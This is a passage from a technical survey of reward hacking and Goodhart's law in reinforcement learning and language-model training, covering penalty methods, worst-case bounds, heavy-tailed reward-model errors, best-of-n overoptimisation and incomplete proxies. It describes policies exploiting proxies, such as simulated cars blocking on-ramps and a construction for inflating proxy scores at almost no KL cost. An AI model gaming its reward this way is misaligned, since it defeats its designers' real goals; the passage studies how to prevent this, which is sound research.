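Proxy P illustrates the theorem. When E makes up 1 percent of the reference policy's outputs, r is 0.94. A policy that always gives A raises the proxy by 1.21 standard deviations at a χ² of 3.0. The theorem guarantees a target gain of at least 0.64, and the true gain is 1.24. A policy that always gives E raises the proxy more, by 1.54, but its χ² is 99, so the bound is −2.1 and the true change is −2.0. The proxy alone ranks E above A, but subtracting the penalty ranks A above E.

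The theorem helps only if the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, since otherwise χ² is infinite. Even then, a positive guarantee may not exist. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both proxy and target, yet no policy has a bound above zero. Maximising the bound in such a task still prevents reward hacking, since keeping the reference policy gives a bound of zero, but it may not improve the target.

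If a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most ε times the target's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. An error of a tenth of the variance therefore guarantees only that r is at least 0.9, which calls for a penalty of up to 0.44 standard deviations.

### What the penalty did in experiments

The cars that blocked the on-ramps in the traffic simulator raised the average speed because highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this behaviour is very rare under the reference policy and incurs a large occupancy penalty.

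The best penalised policy scored −1.15 thousand, compared with −2.28 thousand for the reference policy, −0.93 thousand for training on the target, and −57.38 thousand for the unpenalised proxy. The table shows how much the score depends on penalty strength, using the median over five training runs with a chi-squared occupancy penalty. The second column shows the correlation at which the formula for λ would give each strength.

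| Penalty strength (best = 1) | Implied correlation | Target value (thousands) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.999 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 1 | 0.98 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
| 2.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.85 | 0.29 |

A designer who assumed that average speed had no correlation with commute times would still have improved on the reference policy. One who assumed a correlation of 0.999 would have done almost as badly as with no penalty. At half the best penalty strength, the median looks fine, but the spread shows that some runs collapsed. Too strong a penalty is therefore safer than too weak a one, because it gives up only some of the gain when a weak penalty can lose all of it.

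The kind of penalty matters more in the insulin task than in traffic. In the insulin task, penalties on action probabilities alone reached −73.4 thousand at best, slightly below the reference policy's −72.6 thousand, while a penalty on occupancy reached −47.6 thousand. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that none of the usual penalties on action probabilities can rule out reward hacking in every environment. For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

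Their language-model experiment used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the target and a 70-million-parameter one as the proxy. The reference policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the collapse, but they improved the score by only about half a point, compared with the seven points lost without a penalty.

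The chi-squared penalty had a clearer advantage in reliability. Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, compare the trained models' answers with the reference policy's. Over five runs, models trained with the chi-squared penalty won between 52 and 54 percent of comparisons. With the KL penalty, the range was 12 to 54 percent because one run ended in reward hacking even at the best penalty strength.

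### Planning for the worst target

A designer who knows only r could also ask how bad the target might be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat training as a contest against an opponent who may choose any target that has correlation r with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. They solve the opponent's problem exactly, which gives

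target gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

in the same units as before. Their method trains the policy to make the right-hand side as large as possible.

Take a policy with a proxy gain of g = 1.5 and χ² = 4. The second square root is then √1.75, or 1.32. At r = 0.6 the bound is 0.90 − 1.06 = −0.16, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy. At r = 0.9, with g and χ² unchanged, the bound is 1.35 − 0.58 = 0.77, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.77 standard deviations.

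Laidlaw's bound gives −0.17 and 0.70 for the same cases. The 2026 bound is never lower, because it is the exact worst case. But algebra shows that both become positive at the same point, when g exceeds √(1 − r²) · √χ², which here means r above 0.66. For a given policy, the 2026 bound can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but it never guarantees an improvement where the earlier bound doesn't. The two training methods can still produce different policies.

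Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the same kinds of task. The table gives target values, and its last two columns give the worst case, in standard deviations, over all targets with the assumed correlation. Liu's traffic reference policy scores −1,004 and Laidlaw's scored −2,280, so the raw traffic figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Task | Reference policy | Laidlaw's method | Worst-case method | Worst case, Laidlaw's method | Worst case, worst-case method |
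|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The worst-case method improves worst-case performance, often by a factor of ten or far more. It did better on the actual target in the pandemic task, slightly better in the insulin task, and worse in the traffic and language model tasks. Guarding against every conceivable target reduces performance when the actual target is benign.

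The last column also shows how loose these guarantees are in practice. Staying with the reference policy has a worst case of 0, and every figure in the column is negative, so none of the trained policies was guaranteed to be an improvement. All four policies from the worst-case method still improved on the actual target. Some figures are enormously negative because an opponent may assign extremely low values to steps that the reference policy almost never takes.

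Restricting the opponent improves results, but the strength of the guarantee depends on which features the opponent can use. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the target is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. The resulting policies reached −675 in traffic and −9.90 in the pandemic task, both better than the general worst-case method. If the target used only features that also appear in the proxy, the worst case was positive, at 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. The worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the opponent could use the real target's features, including commute time and political cost.

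### Why the target rises and then falls

The worst-case bound depends on two angles. The first, θ, is the angle between the proxy and the target when each step is weighted by how often the reference policy takes it, and its cosine is their correlation. The second, φ, is the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy has moved, and its cosine is g/√χ². The bound equals √χ² · cos(θ + φ), so it is positive when the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees. In the worked example, φ is 41 degrees. A correlation of 0.6 gives a θ of 53 degrees and a total of 94, so the bound is negative. A correlation of 0.9 gives a θ of 26 degrees and a total of 67, so the bound is positive.

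Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of picture to explain why optimisation often helps at first and then does damage. They use the unweighted angle from the STARC work and the flat-faced solid whose points are policies. They treat training as a path through this solid that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. In the interior, the path runs straight along the proxy's direction, and the target rises too as long as the angle between proxy and target is below 90 degrees. When the path hits a face, it turns and follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the target. The path turns again at each further face, and the target may start to fall at any of these turns.

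The five outputs are small enough to trace the whole path. The solid then consists of all ways of dividing probability among the outputs, and the path hits a face whenever some output's probability reaches zero. Start with all five equally likely and optimise P:

| Output that disappears | Speed of proxy gain | Proxy afterwards | Target afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | – | 0.72 | 0.50 |
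| D | 1 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.29 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| A | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

The speed is the proxy gain per unit of distance through the solid, relative to its starting value. At first, probability moves mainly away from D, which both the proxy and the target rate as poor. Once D has no probability left, the proxy rises further mainly by shifting probability from C to E, and the target begins to fall. Q, by contrast, treats B, C, D and E alike, so all four disappear together and the path runs straight to A, without a turn at which the target could start to fall.

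To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small grids, trees and random environments. They drew pairs of random rewards, took one of each pair as the target and blended it with the other to make proxies at various angles to the target. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the target reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased, so even for arbitrary rewards a fall is common but not the rule. Falls were less likely at small angles, which leave less room for a turn to point away from the target.

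### Stopping early

The geometry also shows when to stop. As the path turns, its direction makes a growing angle φ with the proxy, and the speed of proxy gain falls in proportion to cos φ. If the target lies somewhere within θ of the proxy, the next step could lower it once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently once cos φ drops below sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is therefore to stop as soon as

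proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ · (length of the proxy's direction).

The designer can observe everything in this rule except θ. With θ = 30 degrees, training stops when the speed of proxy gain has fallen to half its maximum. With θ = 10 degrees, it can continue until the speed falls to 17 percent of the maximum. The rule provably prevents a fall in any target within angle θ of the proxy. If the speed only decreases, as it does on the steepest path, the rule also picks the point on the path with the best worst case.

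In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The rule loses reward because it stops when the least favourable target within the angle would stop rising, even though most of the targets would have kept rising. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

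Stopping in time limits the damage from a bad proxy but cannot make it a good one. For P, whose true angle is 78 degrees, the rule stops as soon as D has disappeared, which is the best point on the path. The target there is 0.55, barely above the 0.50 at the start and far below the 1.0 that A would give.

### Does the designer know how close the proxy is?

The stopping rule and every guarantee for correlated proxies depend on a number that describes the unknown target, and that number may be wrong. In the example with five outputs, training on P stops in the right place if the assumed angle is above about 38 degrees. At 20 degrees it stops after C has gone, with a target value of 0.53, and at 10 degrees the value is 0.40. At 5 degrees training never stops early and ends at E, with a value of 0. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that with too small an angle the result can be as bad as training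 without the rule. Overestimating the angle loses some reward but keeps the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues' tests do not fit the same asymmetry for r, although the traffic table above does. They trained their worst-case method with nine assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. In traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a better target value than the reference policy, while in the pandemic and insulin tasks only values of 0.7 and above did. An assumed r of 0.1 in traffic gave −1,428 against the reference policy's −1,004, even though assuming a low correlation should be cautious because it strengthens the penalty.

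Liu and colleagues attribute such results to excessive caution, but a policy that was merely too cautious would stay near the reference policy, whose worst case is 0. The policy trained at r = 0.1 had a worst case of about −34,000, so training had evidently failed to find the maximum of its own objective. The most likely weak point is the estimate of χ². Both methods estimate it with a neural network that learns to tell the new policy's steps from the reference policy's, and the steps that the reference policy rarely takes are the hardest to judge and affect the estimate most. In the traffic environment, training that network more thoroughly halved the time that the policy trained with Laidlaw's method spent on steps unseen under the reference policy.

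Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength by the target value it produced, which is possible only in a simulator. Liu and colleagues kept the r with the best worst-case value, which requires no knowledge of the target. In the insulin task they chose 0.9, which gave a target value of −48.2 thousand, although 0.8 would have given −33.3 thousand. The method also tends to favour optimistic values of r, because assuming a higher r improves the calculated worst case for any policy that raises the proxy.

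If experts are available, a designer could instead measure r directly by having them assign target values to a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of the confidence interval for r. If 100 independent cases show a correlation of 0.8, the standard interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, and using 0.72 instead of 0.8 raises the penalty from 0.60 to 0.70 standard deviations. Karwowski and colleagues likewise suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements.

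Sampling is least reliable for the most damaging errors. Suppose the designer of P labels 100 outputs from the reference policy, which produces E 1 percent of the time. There is a 37 percent chance that E is missing from the sample. If it is, proxy and target agree on every labelled output, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, and the formula sets the penalty to zero. Training then moves the policy straight to E. The confidence interval does not reveal the problem, because perfect agreement in the sample shrinks it to a single point. The interval also assumes that proxy and target values roughly follow a bell curve. A proxy with heavy-tailed errors, where rare mistakes are enormous, breaks that assumption even in samples much larger than 100.

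## How noise in a proxy grows under strong selection

How much harm a proxy's rare, enormous mistakes do depends on how hard an optimiser searches for high scores. The simplest model of this problem writes the proxy as a sum,

proxy = target + error,

and asks what happens to the target among the cases with the highest proxy scores. This is the setting of regressional Goodhart, in which selection favours lucky errors along with high target values. Assume at first that the error is independent of the target, so that good and bad cases are equally likely to get a lucky score.

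### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose target and error both follow bell curves, and let ρ be the correlation between proxy and target. A case that lies z standard deviations above average on the proxy then lies, on average, ρz standard deviations above average on the target. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-100 gains

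2.51 × ρ

standard deviations of target value. That is 1.25 at ρ = 0.5 and 2.26 at ρ = 0.9. For other values of n only the first number changes, to 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for a thousand, so the closer proxy wins at every selection strength. More selection is also a poor substitute for closeness. With ρ = 0.5, matching the 2.26 would take about 180,000 draws.

The proxy exaggerates these gains. Gao and colleagues show that in this model the real share of any rise in the proxy is

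Var(target)/(Var(target) + Var(error)),

which equals ρ². At ρ = 0.5, the winner of 100 draws scores 5.0 target standard deviations above average on the proxy, of which 1.25 come from the target and 3.76 from error. With 10,000 draws the error in the winning score grows to 5.8, but the target also rises, to 1.93.

The proxy is less informative among the selected cases. Within the top 1 percent of proxy scores, a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target falls to 0.54, and one of 0.5 falls to 0.18. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this correlation tends to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. The decline does no harm, since the average target value keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends the result to bell-curve errors that are correlated with the target. As long as the target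 varies more than the error, the average target value still rises, though the correlation changes how fast.

### Two proxies with the same correlation

Real errors don't have to follow a bell curve. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except one in a thousand, picked at random, which it overrates by ten standard deviations of target value. The correlation between its scores and the target is 0.95. The table compares its best-of-n gains with those of two proxies that have bell-curve errors.

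| n | Bell-curve error, ρ = 0.5 | Bell-curve error, ρ = 0.95 | Rare large errors, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.39 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 3.09 | 1.37 |
| 3,000 | 1.77 | 3.38 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 3.67 | 1.50 |

The two proxies with a correlation of 0.95 also have the same mean squared error, and they perform about equally well up to n = 100. At n = 1,000, a batch contains one overrated answer on average, and that answer wins whatever its quality. The proxy with rare large errors then does worse than one with a correlation of only 0.5. It recovers at n = 10,000, where a batch contains about ten overrated answers. They all get the same bonus, so the best of them wins.

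*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains why the damage appears so suddenly. The paper writes the result of best-of-n as a weighted average of target values, where the answer at rank u in the proxy's ranking gets weight n·uⁿ⁻¹. Ranks run from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). At n = 64, the top-scoring 1 percent of answers get 47 percent of the weight. A flaw confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking therefore has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, which is 1,000 in the example.

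### Errors with heavier tails than the target

Strong selection can lose its benefit when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of the error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed quantity. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such an error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average target value among cases above a proxy threshold t returns to the average over all cases as t rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the average is no worse than without selection.

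The proof sorts the cases above the threshold t by target value. Cases with very low target values are rare and need even larger errors to pass, so they contribute little to the average. Cases with target values close to t are also rare, because the target has the lighter tail and a huge error is a more likely way to pass. Cases in between could combine a fairly high target value with a fairly large error, but when errors are heavy-tailed, a single huge error is more likely. Most cases that pass therefore have ordinary target values and huge errors. The tail of the error distribution is so flat there that a slightly higher target value barely raises the chance of passing, so the average target value of these cases is almost the same as the average over all cases.

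If the proxy must exceed 10 for a case to be selected, a case with target value 2 needs an error above 8, while a case with target value 0 needs an error above 10. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 8 is about 80 million times as likely as one above 10, so selection strongly favours the better case. With a flatter tail, where the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, it is only about twice as likely. If the threshold rises to 100 with this flatter tail, the better case is only 6 percent more likely to be selected.

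Exponential tails are the borderline case. Each additional unit of error is less likely by the same factor, so an option with a higher target value keeps the same relative advantage however high the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through an example with a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error. Beyond a certain threshold, stricter selection no longer changes the average target value, which stays at 0.90 if the error averages 0.1 and at 0.58 if it averages 1. The closer proxy therefore still gives the better outcome.

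When errors are heavy-tailed, the target typically rises before it falls, because moderately high scores still carry information about it. Gui and colleagues simulated this with errors from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, the target rose and then fell within 512 draws at all six correlations they tried. A higher correlation shifted the peak and made the fall smaller but never removed it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the target was still rising at 512 draws. In theory it must eventually fall there too, but so slowly that few users of best-of-n would notice.

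El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough estimate of how selective one can be when a proxy's errors follow a power law such as 1/x³. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and target, keeping a smaller share of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, because within that share a higher proxy score goes with a lower target value. The limit is about half of all cases at ρ = 0.9 and 14 percent at ρ = 0.99. Safely picking the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, any positive correlation is enough.

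### Errors that depend on the target

The assumption that errors are independent of the target is the least realistic so far. For example, a reward model that scores a confident tone as if it were knowledge will overrate confident wrong answers the most. When errors depend on the target in this way, even light-tailed errors can undo the gain from selection.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, best-of-n first becomes more accurate and then less, with accuracy falling towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the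 best right one at about

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If right answers have a mean proxy score 1 higher than wrong answers and a standard deviation of 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 and about 3,000 when it is 1.25. But the proxy ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 71 percent of pairs in the first case and 73 percent in the second, so a test of ranking accuracy would hardly distinguish them.

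Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normally distributed errors whose spread varies with the target. Under strong enough selection, the selected answers come from the level of target value where errors vary most. Suppose poor answers have a target value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2, while good answers have a target value of 2 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. To score 10 on the proxy, a poor answer needs an error of five standard deviations and a good one needs eight. In simulations where the worst answers had the most variable errors, best-of-n ended up worse than random choice, even though one of the failing proxies ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

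Making a proxy more accurate on good answers can therefore reduce the gain from strong selection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the target follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for target values between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. Under strong selection, most of the cases that pass are ordinary ones that the proxy overrates, because the best cases have no error to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues say the average target value of the selected cases approaches 0, but it approaches 1, because higher target values still make passing more likely within the noisy range. Either limit caps the gain, whereas stronger selection would raise the average without limit if the error had the same spread everywhere.

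The worst outcome combines dependence with a heavy tail. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, the target is never below zero, and the chance that the error exceeds x, for a case with target value g, is

exp[−g · ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)],

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter overall tail. An error of size x is plausible only if g is about (η/x)^(b−1) or less, so the highest proxy scores belong to cases with almost no target value. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes this worse. The average target falls as 1/t² when b = 3 and as 1/t³ when b = 4.

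The same paper defines four regimes by what happens as the proxy threshold rises:

| Regime | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the target approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed target, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero but the target still approaches its maximum | Bell-curve target and error |
| Weak | The average target stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed target, heavy-tailed independent error |
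| Strong | The average target falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest when the target is low |

Papers define the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who introduced the two labels, call the law strong whenever further selection does harm. If the target rises and then returns to its average, the law is strong by their definition but weak by a later one.

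### How a proxy can soar at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual KL penalty can fail completely to contain errors in a proxy. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

The construction raises the probability of exceeding a high score t to c/t and keeps the relative probabilities of answers the same above t and below it. The average proxy score then rises by about c or more, since a share c/t of answers now scores above t. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed proxy, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

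Suppose p = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 10,000, the new policy gives an extreme answer one time in a thousand, gains at least 10 points of proxy score and moves only 0.02 nats from the reference policy. With t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires a move of only 0.0003 nats. For comparison, a move of 0.02 nats could raise a normally distributed proxy by at most 0.2 standard deviations. The target hardly changes, because 999 answers in a thousand are as before. The chi-squared divergence is much larger, about a million for t = 10,000.

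The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Best-of-n cannot produce them, because it makes an answer at most n times as likely, while the policy for t = 10,000 makes extreme answers a billion times as likely. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent and the target has no upper bound, loosening the KL penalty raises the target without limit.

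Only experiments can show which case applies to real reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from the language model Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked light-tailed. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, a smaller reward model's scores also looked light-tailed, but Starling's were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme Starling scores. Using the best one in 1 percent of answers would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the score by only about 0.02 points, whereas the theorem describes large gains from very little divergence. These results are reassuring about Starling, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and 16,000 answers are too few to learn much about one-in-a-million mistakes.

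In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that gives more weight to large changes in probability. One member is log(1 + χ²), a rescaled version of the chi-squared divergence. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting this divergence also limits the rise in reward. In experiments with deliberately heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, this divergence kept the proxy and target closer together than KL did. However, limiting how far the proxy can rise does not guarantee that the target rises with it.

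### The gold reward model experiments

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments remain the reference point for how the target responds to optimisation in language models. In place of human judges, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy while recording the true score with the gold model.

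With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, two curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and β controls the eventual fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. OpenAI separately reported that, on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the target began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats.

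Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training a reward model four times on the same 2,000 comparisons had no effect, while using 8,000 different ones clearly helped. A larger language model reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

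These experiments give some support for choosing the closer proxy. Reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons performed about equally well at n = 1,000, whether that loss came from model size or from the amount of data. Gao and colleagues call this weak evidence, and all their proxies came from one family with the same architecture, so their errors were probably similar in kind.

The gold model is a proxy for human judgement. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The smooth curves average over many prompts and measure agreement with the gold model, including its mistakes.

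### What later work confirmed and revised

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted those results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

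Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues later found an upper limit on the achievable gain that rises only slowly with that number. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one can cause overoptimisation. The gain still grew slowly when noise flipped a third of the preference labels.

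Explanations of the fall have changed more. Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent bell-curve errors cannot produce one, and the scores of the two public reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on the target, and that optimisation favours features that the proxy scores highly but people dislike. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors while the public ones had light-tailed errors. The theoretical analysis in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) also traces the fall mainly to errors among high-scoring answers. In its simulations, proxies that were inaccurate on those answers looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed at a larger one.

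Under strong selection, the average size of a proxy's error matters less than how heavy the error's tail is compared with the target's and whether the largest errors fall on poor cases. Consistent with this, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy led to clearly different overoptimisation.

Average accuracy is still a useful warning sign at moderate selection strength. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving short programming tasks, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than the average answer. For Nemotron-340B, the largest model among them, any selection made the results worse. Ranking accuracy was almost as good as a direct measure of the top scores at predicting where choosing from fewer answers would help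 (0.97 against 0.98, where 0.5 is chance).

Stronger selection is harder to plan for. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can rule out a fall at a larger n. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The forecast from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 shows that prediction sometimes works, but it required gold scores for the first thousand draws and worked for proxies whose failures had already begun to show in that range. A test with n = 30 would give almost no warning about the reward model that overrates one answer in a thousand.

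## What happens when a proxy leaves out part of the target

A proxy can measure everything it covers without error and still cause harm because of what it leaves out. The proxy in the pandemic simulator had no term for political cost, and the workers in Baker's and Gibbons's pay models put no effort into tasks that the measure ignores. The harm is greater when the covered and omitted parts of the target draw on the same resources, because an optimiser can then raise the proxy by taking resources from the omitted parts.

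### Why omitted attributes end at their floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this competition. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a lowest possible value, its floor. The target and a cost function both increase with every attribute, and the total cost may not exceed a fixed limit. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. An optimiser changes the state gradually, by any route that stays within the limit, until the proxy is as high as the limit allows.

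When the proxy reaches its maximum, every omitted attribute must be at its floor. If one were above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a covered attribute would then raise the proxy, which is impossible if it is already at its maximum.

This argument holds even when the proxy omits very little. If ten equally important attributes vary independently and equally under the reference policy, a proxy that covers nine of them has a correlation of 0.95 with the target. One that covers 99 of 100 has a correlation of 0.995. Full optimisation pushes the missing attribute to its minimum in both cases.

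The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. The target is x + y, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state has x = y = 3.32 and a target value of 6.64. Suppose the world starts at x = y = 3 and the proxy is x alone, because beauty is hard to measure. The table shows one possible route, in which the optimiser first uses up the spare resources and then trades beauty for happiness.

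| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The target rises at first because the proxy can increase without reducing beauty. The last quarter-point gain in happiness then lowers beauty by two points.

The target's final value depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall. If beauty could fall to −10, the proxy would gain only another 0.07, but the target would end at −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete proxy can take the target below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough, if and only if one condition holds. For any level of the target, the states that are reachable with the available resources and at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed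 the resources or push the target below that level.

When attributes cannot fall very low, covering more of them in the proxy improves the outcome a great deal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below 0, fully optimising a proxy that covers one attribute gives a target value of 10. Covering two gives 14.1, covering three gives 17.3 and covering all four gives 20. Each added attribute improves the result, but the result can still be worse than the starting point. A system that starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being has a target value of 16. Optimising revenue and engagement evenly can first raise that value to its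 maximum of 20, with every attribute at 5, and then lower it to 14.1.

### When omission does no harm

A proxy can leave out part of the target and still lead to the best outcome. In another of Neth's examples, the target is x + 2y, and a unit of x takes the same resources to produce as a unit of y. A proxy that counts only y is then perfect, because a unit of resource always adds more to the target when it is used for y.

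Neth argues that the theorem's condition, which the paper calls Compactness, is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the example of happiness and beauty, yet a world that starts at x = y = 2 improves slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because the floor prevents further damage. It is too strong because it excludes any target with a limit to how bad things can get. Squeezing x + y into a scale from 0 to 1 breaks the condition, but the optimiser behaves as before and still ends in the corner without beauty.

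Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that, in every best state, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then never achieves the best result. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. Fully optimising the proxy then makes the target lower than it was at the start. The starting point x = y = 3 meets both conditions, while x = y = 2 meets only Minimal Balance.

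The two conditions match two of the standards for a good outcome, regret and the comparison with the reference policy. Regret in the example is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 from either starting point. Compared with doing nothing, optimising the proxy loses 1.75 from the better start and gains 0.25 from the worse one. Neth adds that if a designer could give up some value to find and optimise the true target, doing so would be worthwhile whenever the value given up is less than the regret.

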